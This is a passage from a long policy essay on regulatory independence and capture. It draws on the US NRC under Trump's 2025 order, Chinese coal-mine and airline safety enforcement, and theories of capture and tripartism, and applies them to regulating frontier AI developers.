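Critics say that the NRC behaves like this. In *Executive Order 14300* (2025), President Donald Trump noted that the United States authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised later had entered commercial operation. He suggested that the NRC charged applicants by the hour to collect fees while holding nuclear power back, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). At the signing, the head of Constellation, which operates nuclear plants, also named regulatory delay as the industry's biggest problem,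 as NBC Los Angeles reported in *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

These figures show that construction collapsed, but not that separation caused it. The NRC was already in charge for the last four years of the period Trump praised. Nuclear plants have also struggled to compete with cheap natural gas, which no change in licensing would have prevented.

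Trump kept the NRC's five-seat structure and did not place it under a ministry that promotes nuclear power, but he gave it some promotional goals. It must decide whether to approve a new reactor within 18 months and whether to let an old one keep operating within 12. He told it to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, and to reconsider radiation limits based on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries some risk. He also set a target of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. A separate order allowed the Departments of Energy and Defense to authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC.

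The NRC has moved quickly since then. POWER reports that by May 2026 the agency had issued a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming and 18 licence renewals. It had also completed one further renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. In March it finalised a new licensing route for advanced reactors, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. The law firm K&L Gates points out in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that, when finalising this route, the NRC dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", on the grounds that its general radiation standards were sufficient.

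In October the NRC let companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had sponsored. In November it set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). It also issued a rule to narrow the work of its expert safety committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer receive every licence renewal application, and would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The changes to the committee were to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections.

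None of this shows that American reactors have become less safe. The NRC may have stopped asking useless questions, and serious accidents are too rare for one or two years of operation to reveal a difference. The loss of staff is more worrying. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and the White House proposed to cut nearly 200 more posts, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026). The October rule depends on experienced staff because applicants must identify where their commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor, as ExecutiveGov notes in *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, and the NRC has to catch any differences they miss.

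### Which separations matter

Renaming an agency or moving it to another ministry changes little by itself. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI but still protected the nuclear programme, and the NRC remained formally independent while a president gave it targets for growth. The US government's AI testing centre is inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. That is a warning sign, but it does not settle whether the centre will report bad results about American companies.

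Control of the budget matters more. The ministry that promotes the industry should not be able to cut safety work to speed up licences, and the regulator should be able to pay for its own experiments, as the NRC could after 1975. Charging companies by the hour rewards the regulator for slow reviews, and charging them only for approvals rewards it for approving. A flat annual levy on developers would avoid both problems, although the legislature could still reduce it.

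Japan's commissioners have strong formal protection, since the prime minister cannot dismiss one for misconduct without the approval of both houses of parliament. In a parliamentary system, however, the prime minister's party often controls at least one house. The American President can pick a new chair from among the commissioners, as Trump did in January 2026. Fixed terms that end in different years would make it harder for one government to replace all the commissioners at once.

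Protected commissioners can still do little if the officials who brief them expect to return to the ministry or to a company. Staff need careers inside the regulator that depend on neither. But a strict ban on moving between the regulator and either of them will deter some experts from joining. In a field as small as frontier AI, an agency that refused everyone from the leading companies might have nobody able to run the tests. It could instead keep recruits away from cases involving their former employer and bar them from returning to that employer for some years.

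Publication makes up for some weakness in the budget, appointments and careers, because it lets outsiders see when officials give way. NISA did not publish or keep records of its evaluations of the tsunami danger, so outsiders could not object. The AEC's hearings made its own experts' doubts public. Governments can easily weaken this protection. After the NRA's secretariat claimed that it did not have to record talks with other ministries, the NRA ordered it to keep records of meetings on nuclear power, but the order did not cover telephone calls. In November 2026 the NRC ended its staff's duty to disclose a hearing file in contested cases.

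An AI regulator could publish its decisions, the reasons for them, and a record of its meetings with the developer and the ministry that promotes the industry. It could not publish everything, since a full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks might help someone build such a weapon.

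## Safety enforcement in China's mines and airlines

The Chinese government owns many of the largest companies in coal mining and aviation, steers the growth of both industries and regulates their safety. In the 1990s both were notorious for fatal accidents. They have since become much safer, but the airlines' record is better and easier to trust.

### Local officials and central rules

Coal mining killed an average of 7,619 people a year in China between 1996 and 2000, according to Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*. China already had a mine safety law of 1993 and coal rules of 1996 that made training for foremen a condition of an operating licence, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015). In 2001 the government put a new State Administration of Work Safety in charge of enforcement, to separate safety from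 production. Before this, bodies such as the Ministry of Coal Industry were responsible for both raising output and keeping mines safe.

However, local safety boards still did most of the enforcement, and many depended on local officials who earned promotion by attracting investment and keeping the economy growing. If a mine dug faster than its ventilation allowed, the county's output rose immediately, while an explosion might never happen, or might happen after the official had left the post.

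Some officials also took money from mine owners. When 81 miners died in one county in July 2001, local officials helped the owner hide the accident. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan, about $410,000, in bribes over the previous two years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*. In the first nine months of 2006, prosecutors charged seven senior mine-safety officials in Shanxi, the main coal province, with corruption.

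The economists Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie tested whether local control made mines more dangerous. In their model, a local government that colludes with a mining firm lets the firm use a more profitable but more dangerous production method. Their draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), uses provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to compare 1998 to 2000, when the industry was decentralised, with the more centralised years before and after. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), reports that decentralisation was associated with higher death rates.

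Other things may have changed in those three years, so the comparison of periods is weak evidence by itself. Jia and Nie also examined whether the effect depended on regulators' characteristics that make collusion easier or harder. Colluding officials may also have hidden deaths, in which case the true increase under local control was probably larger than the recorded one.

### Deaths at politically connected firms

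Fisman and Wang looked for the same kind of protection at individual companies. They studied 276 publicly traded firms in nine dangerous industries, including coal mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They found 1,332 deaths by checking company reports and government records, then searching newspapers when neither had the information. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or an official of at least that rank in the provincial or central government.

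Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms. Connected firms were also larger and more often state-owned, but their death rate was still about three times as high after Fisman and Wang adjusted for size, state ownership, profitability, industry, province and year. Among firms that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, the rate with a connection was more than double the rate without one, and the result held when they compared each firm with itself over time.

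This last comparison addresses the possibility that connected firms simply do more dangerous work, but it cannot rule out that a firm hires a former mayor just as it expands into riskier projects. The gap was also smallest in coal mining, so the study's evidence is weakest for the industry with the worst reputation. Fisman and Wang suggest that the gap may be small there because isolated mines can hide deaths more easily.

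They also searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations at the firms whose connections had changed. The table gives the share of firm-years with such a report.

| | No deaths that year | At least one death that year |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0% | 16.0% |
| Not connected | 4.6% | 15.8% |

Connections to powerful people seem to have protected firms from inspection until they had a fatal accident. The difference in the first column could be due to chance, since there were few reports of any kind, and newspapers may have been slower to report on connected firms. But share prices also support this explanation. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected firms lost over 8% of their value relative to other firms, which suggests that investors expected the protection to end.

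The executives themselves faced less risk. In 26 cases a firm lost its political connection in the year after a fatal accident, and in 19 of those the connected executives took senior posts at other companies.

### Death ceilings, promotion and mine closures

In 2004 the central government began setting each province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths. Provinces divided their limits among their cities. From 2005 some provinces also adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if they missed their targets. In mid-2014, 11 of the 31 provincial governments still had no such rule.

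Fisman and Wang use a model to explain why a rule like this might have a sudden effect. Suppose a firm that skimps on safety has a chance h of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and that an accident in the first brings enough scrutiny to prevent one in the second. The chance of an accident over both periods is then h + (1 − h)h, or h(2 − h). Let D be the damage an accident does to the regulator's career, and A the cost to the regulator of auditing the firm, including trouble from its friends in government. Even if the regulator is sure that the firm is skimping, an audit is worthwhile only if

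h(2 − h) × D > A

As an invented example, let h be 10% and D be 100, which makes the left side 19. If the regulator loses 5 by auditing an ordinary firm and 25 by auditing a connected one, it will audit only the ordinary firm. Raising D to 120 brings the left side to 22.8, which is still too low for the regulator to audit the connected firm. Raising D to 150 brings it to 28.5, and the regulator starts to audit both. A large enough threat to careers could therefore have most of its effect on the best-protected firms.

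Fisman and Wang found that death rates fell where provinces adopted the promotion rules, mainly at connected firms, roughly as the model predicted. But provinces that relied heavily on coal were more likely to adopt the rules, so the rules may not account for all of the fall. The model also predicted that connections would stop raising profits once they no longer protected firms, yet connected firms stayed more profitable and kept hiring former officials. Fisman and Wang think these firms began using their influence for other purposes, since their pollution fines fell after the rules came in. They added that explanation after the simpler model had failed, but it suggests that if a government enforces one rule strictly and others loosely, firms may use their influence to get around the others.

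The government also closed small mines and merged others into larger companies. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting* reports more than 9,000 small coal mines closed since 2006. In 2012 the authorities promised to shut 20,000 illegal and unsafe mines by 2015.

Enforcing a mine closure depends less on inspectors staying honest than enforcing a gas limit does, because anyone can see whether trucks are leaving a mine that is supposed to be shut. Consolidating mines leaves fewer sites to inspect and gives owners more money for ventilation and equipment. Neither measure protects miners completely. Seven miners died in an illegal mine that flooded in northern China while the closures were under way.

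### How much of the fall in deaths was real

An official can meet a death ceiling by preventing deaths or by leaving them out of the report. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) looked for underreporting by examining the figures close to the ceilings. If a province's ceiling is 100 deaths, totals just above 100 should be about as common as totals just below it, because officials cannot choose exactly how many people die. In every category of accidental death, they instead found a sharp break in the reported figures at the ceiling.

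The researchers take this as a sign of manipulation. A province near its limit in December could instead shut its mines until the new year, which would prevent some deaths or at least delay them. But reports are much easier to control this precisely than accidents are. The study also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives as well. Some of this further decline may be real, but officials with more to lose from a bad figure also have more reason to falsify it.

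The long-term decline in deaths could be real even if officials falsified counts near a ceiling. A province that reports 99 deaths instead of 103 has hidden only four. Eco-Business reports 931 coal-mining deaths nationally in 2014, 88% below the average for 1996 to 2000, even though output had grown. If officials had counted every death in the 1990s and hidden half of them in 2014, the true fall would still have been 76%. They would have had to hide about seven of every eight deaths in 2014 for there to have been no fall.

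The older figures were incomplete too, as the cover-up of 2001 shows. When stricter disclosure rules took effect in 2008, the share of listed firms that reported at least one death rose eightfold in a year. Better reporting would raise the later figures relative to the older ones, so most of the decline is probably real.

Single-year figures are harder to trust. Deaths per million tons of coal fell by a third in 2012, to 0.374, and closing unsafe mines and underreporting deaths could both have contributed. It is also unclear which policy saved the most lives, because the government closed mines, changed promotion rules and encouraged better technology during the same years.

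### The explosion at Liushenyu

On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 people and left two missing, in China's deadliest mining accident since 2009. The National Mine Safety Administration had put the mine on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 because of its high gas content, according to Fortune (2026). So the central government already knew of the main hazard. It may have known less about the mine's layout, since rescuers found that the company's blueprints did not match the tunnels.

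Dialogue Earth's *Deadly mine explosion in China linked to rising coal production* reports that the Chinese magazine Caixin suggested the company had illegally exceeded its production limit. According to the National Herald's *China detains officials after coal mine tragedy; Xi urges stronger safety inspections*, the government had also been encouraging record coal output for energy security. Investigators then called for a national review of hidden work sites, falsified monitoring records and false counts of workers underground. All of these prevent access, the second enforcement step, because inspectors cannot, for example, measure the gas in a tunnel they do not know exists.

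Shanxi had suspended work at 109 mines within three days. National coal output in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier, after safety checks tightened supply, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). The government was able to stop production and willing to accept the lost output, but it did so widely only after 82 people had died. Similarly, newspapers reported violations at the politically connected firms in Fisman and Wang's study only in years with deaths.

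Disciplinary investigators also investigated the regulators. The Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026) names the head of the county's enforcement team, his deputy and a brigade leader. Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026) reports that the deputy head of the province's emergency management department is also under investigation. The investigations do not prove that these officials protected the mine.

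The State Council, China's cabinet, set up a separate inquiry into the Shanxi coal mine explosion to establish the responsibility of the company, the regulators and the local authorities. Its members include Shanxi's provincial government, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (2026), so the province is helping to judge its own conduct.

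### How Chinese airlines became safer

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) was once both the country's airline and its regulator. Stretton's *Chinese Airline Industry Blossoms* recounts that in the late 1970s CAAC flew mostly obsolete Soviet aircraft, and only officials and soldiers could travel on them. During the 1980s the government began to divide the fleet among separate airlines. In 2002 it removed the main airlines from CAAC's control but kept them under state ownership, so CAAC no longer had to run the airlines it inspected.

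Air travel grew faster than the rules and skills it needed. In the second half of 1992, five crashes killed 310 people, just over a fifth of the world's deaths in civilian air crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*. State newspapers printed unusually blunt criticism of CAAC by senior officials. Officials could not have hidden the loss of an airliner, as a county could for a time with the deaths of 81 miners, because the passengers had families waiting at the airport.

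Crashes also threatened the growth the government wanted. Passengers could choose another airline or stay at home, and one aviation analyst told CKGSB, a Chinese business school, that in 1996 he refused to fly on any Chinese carrier. Boeing and Airbus wanted to sell aircraft to an industry that people trusted. New York University's Marron Institute credits the recovery to an overhaul after 2002 in which China copied and applied good foreign rules. Pasztor's 2007 account, *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*, credits foreign help combined with a determined regulator.

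Foreign bodies could also check whether China applied the rules it had copied. FlightGlobal's *The 1990s milestones in the new industry safety standards system include* describes compulsory audits of national aviation regulators. Auditors gave a government their findings, returned to see whether it had acted on them, and could publish the report if it had not. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration set safety criteria for foreign airlines that shared flights with American ones. The American airline had to prove that its partner met them, so a Chinese carrier that wanted American passengers through such a partnership had to satisfy an airline whose own reputation was at stake.

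In 2007 Pasztor described China as an acclaimed leader in air safety, even though its airlines' flight hours had often grown by more than 10% a year. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* reports, citing the UN's aviation agency, that China's accident rate was far below the world's between 2008 and 2021. After a 2010 crash that killed 44 people, no crash of a Chinese commercial flight killed more than five people until 2022, according to One News Page's *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines*. Newer aircraft must have helped, and aviation became safer in other countries too, so CAAC's enforcement does not explain all of the improvement.

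On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. CAAC issued a preliminary report within about a month but had not published a final report by May 2026. In 2025 it refused a request for information. The aviation blog Live and Let's Fly quotes the refusal: "Disclosure may endanger national security and social stability."

The most important evidence became public in the United States, whose investigators had examined the flight recorders because Boeing built the aircraft. In May 2026 they released data under the US freedom of information law. The data showed that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) quotes a safety analyst who concludes from the data that somebody moved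 the switches by hand and did not try to restart the engines.

If a pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately, investigators can learn little from the crash about maintenance or ordinary flying skill. They might learn something about how airlines monitor pilots' mental health, but other airlines can learn from that only if the investigators publish their findings. Although CAAC could not hide the crash, it has so far avoided explaining it.

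### Why aviation did better than coal

State ownership cannot explain the difference, since the government owned the main airlines both when they were dangerous and when they were safe. In Fisman and Wang's study, adjusting for state ownership did not change the effect of firms' political connections. Airlines had corruption too. In November 2026 a court sentenced a former chairman of China Eastern to 14 years in prison for bribery, according to ch-aviation's *China Eastern Airlines ex-chair gets 14 years for bribery*.

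How easily a company can hide its failures probably matters more. The chance of detection, p in the compliance condition, is close to 1 for a plane crash, but not for the careless maintenance that may come before it. A mine owner can falsify gas readings and, with the county's help, even hide deaths. Frontier AI developers are more like mines in this respect, because they can keep bad test results to themselves.

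The industries also differ in who enforces the rules. A national regulator can deal directly with a few large airlines, and no county could protect an airline from foreign auditors. In mining, the central government needed county officials to watch thousands of mines, and these officials gained from coal output. The promotion rules were meant to offset that incentive, but they gave local officials a reason to hide deaths as well as prevent them.

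Safety also helped airlines grow, because a dangerous airline frightens its own customers. It did not help mines in the same way, since coal from a dangerous mine burns just as well in a power station, and the people at risk are miners who may have few other job options. The Chinese government therefore had to impose safety on coal mines against the interests of owners and counties, which visibly reduced output, while in aviation it could plan for safety and growth together.

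Two industries are too few to show which of these conditions is necessary. The conditions occur together in aviation, and mining differs from aviation in many other ways, from geology to the education of the workforce. Coal deaths also fell greatly even though mining had neither passengers nor foreign auditors, which suggests that those two conditions should not be given too much weight. Jia and Nie's comparison across periods and Fisman and Wang's comparison of firms are better evidence for the narrower claim that enforcement suffers when the officials closest to a firm share in its success. Both studies concern China, where officials depend on superiors for promotion and newspapers have limited freedom to expose them, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

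## How relations between state and society affect enforcement

Many of the Chinese officials who protected mines had a stake in their output. But a regulator can come to favour an industry without bribes or growth targets if it deals only with that industry. Officials at an honest AI agency with no duty to promote the industry would still learn about new models mainly from the developers' engineers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the dominant technology companies that supply policymakers with expertise have interests of their own.

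The agency also needs political support. If it blocks a release, the developer will complain to ministers right away, while the people the decision protected may never hear of it. Ministers who hear only from the developer have a reason to give way.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A state can compel people, which no company can. An industry may use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer entry barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

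Voters put up with this because they are hard to organise. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group of producers can act together more easily than a large number of consumers. Suppose a safety rule would cost four developers $250 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The public would gain three times what the developers lost. But each developer could justify spending millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend it for the sake of $10.

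Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where rail journeys were longer, which meant trucks competed less with trains. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, half the limit for a truck that served one station and so did not compete with the railway. However, limits were also looser where the roads were better, as they would be if officials were simply protecting the roads.

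Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although scholars now closely associate the phrase with him. His theory suggests two dangers for AI. Developers may weaken a safety rule, or the largest developers may support a rule that keeps out their competitors.

### What counts as proof of capture

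Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture too easily. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission, because the railways could make use of the commission. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

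Carpenter and Moss also object to Stigler's habit of inferring the purpose of a rule from its effects. Nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
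- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely publish their intentions. In Japan, the Diet's investigators needed legal powers to get the nuclear regulator's papers. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may lead to underdiagnosis, because they think overdiagnosis is far more common at present.

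They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces but does not eliminate the benefits of regulation. Suppose a testing rule costs society $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, but developers get it weakened so that it prevents only $4 billion. The public loses $6 billion of protection but is still $3 billion better off than with no rule, so abolishing the rule because of capture would make things worse.

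### Adding a third party

A close relationship between a regulator and a firm has benefits too. Reiss (2012) notes that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and thinks that only evidence can show when closeness serves the public. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed tripartism to keep these benefits without the collusion. Tripartism brings a public-interest group into the dealings between regulator and firm.

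Their argument, first made in the article *Tripartism* (1991), starts from a game in which a firm can comply with a rule in good faith or evade it, and an agency can enforce the rule flexibly or strictly. The payoffs below are invented.

| Firm | Agency | Payoff to the firm | Payoff to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | 4 | 4 |
| Complies | Strict | 0 | 5 |
| Evades | Flexible | 5 | 0 |
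| Evades | Strict | 2 | 2 |

If they meet only once, the firm does better by evading and the agency by being strict, whatever the other does, so each gets 2. If they meet repeatedly, each can cooperate for as long as the other does, and get 4 every time. Let T be the payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner (5), R the payoff from mutual cooperation (4), P the payoff when neither cooperates (2) and S the payoff to the exploited side (0). Let δ be the weight that each side gives to the next meeting compared with the present one. Cooperation can last if

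δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S)

The thresholds here are 1/3 and 1/4, so the next meeting must matter more than a third as much as the current one. Frontier developers release models often, which should help. But a developer that expects its next release to decide the race with its competitors will care little about later meetings.

Repeated cooperation can turn into collusion as officials come to share the firm's point of view. Let α be the weight that the agency gives to the firm's payoff, with the remaining 1 − α on its own. When a firm evades the rule, the agency's gain from becoming strict is

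(1 − α)(P − S) + α(P − T) = 2 − 5α

An agency that gives more than 40% of the weight to the firm's payoff will therefore let the firm evade. The agency's gain from being strict with a compliant firm is 1 − 5α, so it gains nothing from strictness once α reaches 20%. With a weight between 20% and 40%, the agency treats a compliant firm flexibly but still punishes evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. But the firm would like to push the weight past 40%, where it can evade the rule and get 5 instead of 4.

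Governments can make collusion harder by rotating officials, limiting their discretion or giving one agency several industries to regulate, but *Tripartism* points out that these measures also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give a public-interest group the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the right to bring enforcement cases itself. The group could then punish evasion that the agency overlooks. Suppose its punishment leaves the firm with a payoff of 2, just as the agency's would. The firm then gains nothing from evasion even if the agency is friendly, so it also gains nothing by making the agency friendlier.

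The firm could capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite argue that other groups must be able to contest the group's position. They describe an Australian consumer federation that, in the early 1980s, had the resources to sit on only about 50 product standards committees. It could rely on the standards association to warn it when another committee needed a consumer representative, because the association knew that the federation would probably find out anyway and make trouble. The federation sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which preserved the threat that it would join later.

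A group could also block useful cooperation by treating every compromise as a betrayal. If a firm expects punishment whether or not it complies, it has little reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite again rely on competition for the seat to prevent this, and discuss ways to make the choice of group democratic. Political parties could list in their election platforms the groups they would admit, or citizens could receive vouchers to give to groups they trust.

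*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. In 1991, Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it held. Braithwaite has since put it more strongly, summarising the argument on his website's *Responsive Regulation* page as the claim that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part.

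Giving a third party full access would be hard in frontier AI, because some test results are too dangerous to publish. A government could give security clearance to a few experts from outside groups and let them see these results in confidence. It would probably also have to fund the groups, since few could afford people who can judge such tests, and a group funded by the developers would be a poor check on them.

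### Ties beyond business

Peter Evans's later work gives another reason to involve people outside the industry. In essays from around 2008 onward on the twenty-first-century developmental state, he argued that officials needed ties with citizens' organisations as well as business. He thought growth increasingly depended on people's health and skills, and business leaders are a poor source of information on what a clinic or school needs.

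Evans was writing about services that people want, so his argument does not transfer directly to rules that restrict companies. But AI safety has a similar gap in knowledge. Hospitals, banks and schools that use a model may see it fail in ways its developer has not noticed or has not reported.

Carpenter's earlier book, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), examines how agencies gain the political strength to act on what they know, using US federal departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won new powers because their officials had a reputation for competence among many different groups, from farmers to reformers. Politicians found it politically damaging to overrule an agency with such varied supporters, and no single group could control it. The Interior Department lacked this reputation and gained much less independence.

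Carpenter's account covers only a few agencies from one country's past, and an agency may have gained its reputation partly because politicians already let it do its job. Still, the account suggests why an AI regulator should build support before its first serious dispute. The regulator could publish useful safety guidance, help hospitals and banks fix problems with the models they use, and earn a reputation for fair testing. If it then refused a release, the minister would hear from the regulator's supporters as well as from the developer.

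A regulator can care too much about its reputation, as Japan's nuclear regulators did before Fukushima. An AI agency that had publicly approved a model might likewise be slow to admit it had missed a danger.

### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024, mostly with experts on US policy. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the most common answers.

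| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academics, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to executives and engineers | 7 |
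| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The counts show how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. At the time of the study, the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so it provides little evidence about pressure on inspectors.

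Wei and colleagues also cite figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Such a large imbalance affects which problems officials hear about, although companies do have more to discuss with officials than most groups do.

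More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched 100 news articles for 27 possible mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. Attempts to shape public debate, and companies' violations or contentious readings of existing laws, were among the most frequent. One of the most common accompanying arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture there is. News articles can report lobbying that failed, and journalists will miss what companies do in private.

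Companies and their backers also spend on elections. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues report that the firm, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have since backed tens of millions of dollars in political spending to promote industry-friendly policies. Such spending may influence even legislators who receive none of it, because they know it could go to an opponent.

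The defeat of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, shows how hard it is to prove that industry influence amounts to capture. The bill would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI developers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential but was lobbying against a safety provision fifteen months later. Large parts of the industry fought the bill, while Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hesitant support. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill could hurt California's innovation economy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

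The companies' actions and aims are on record, which satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss's test. But the veto counts as capture only if the bill was in the public interest and the lobbying helped cause the veto. The bill's opponents denied that it was in the public interest, and Newsom might have vetoed it without the lobbying.

A large company can also appeal to a regulator's political superiors. Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to a September 2026 Politico story cited in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). This second-hand report does not show that the call changed the President's mind, but it does reveal a weakness in tripartism, because giving a public-interest group a seat at the agency does not give it access to the President. An agency with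 its own supporters, like those Carpenter studied, would be more likely to withstand this kind of lobbying.

### Employees and the public

A developer's employees often know more about its safety problems than any outside group. Staff at AI companies have begun to apply public pressure, as with the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter can put an issue on the agenda, but a regulator enforcing a rule needs details, such as which test a company skipped and who decided to skip it.

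Whistleblowers can raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance condition, by reporting breaches. In the earlier example, where obeying the rule cost $30 million and the state detected 10% of breaches, a developer that broke the rule could expect to lose only $10 million. If there is also an independent 30% chance that an employee reports the breach, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, and the expected loss rises to $37 million. Obeying the rule is then cheaper than breaking it, even though the state has not hired more inspectors.

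Employees are more likely to report if the law protects them from retaliation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger does not have this protection, though California's general whistleblower law may cover reports of illegal conduct.

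The EU's AI Act instead relies on a general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors. The directive covers reports of breaches of the Act, so someone who reports a danger the Act does not address may have less protection. Neither approach helps much if the agency receiving the report has nobody who can understand it.

The wider public favours safety rules but pays less attention to them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25% rated the benefits as high. In a British survey cited by Birhane and colleagues, 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Answering a survey does not commit anyone to voting on the issue, and Stigler expected large, unorganised groups like these majorities to lose to a small industry.

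Data centres may be an exception, because people living near a proposed site know they would be affected and can organise. Some lawmakers have called for a nationwide pause in construction, according to the R Street Institute. Birhane and colleagues report that Meta has spent millions of dollars on advertisements presenting data centres as a benefit to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico, so it evidently thinks local opinion matters. Residents could therefore have leverage over developers, but they are likely to use it to get quieter buildings or cheaper electricity, which would not make AI models safer.

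### Safety rules that keep out competitors

Some critics fear that safety advocates will help the leading AI companies capture regulation. The R Street Institute bases this worry on Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". In Yandle's example, Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers support the ban because it removes their legal competitors. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay for a $20 million safety test, while a new company might have to give up.

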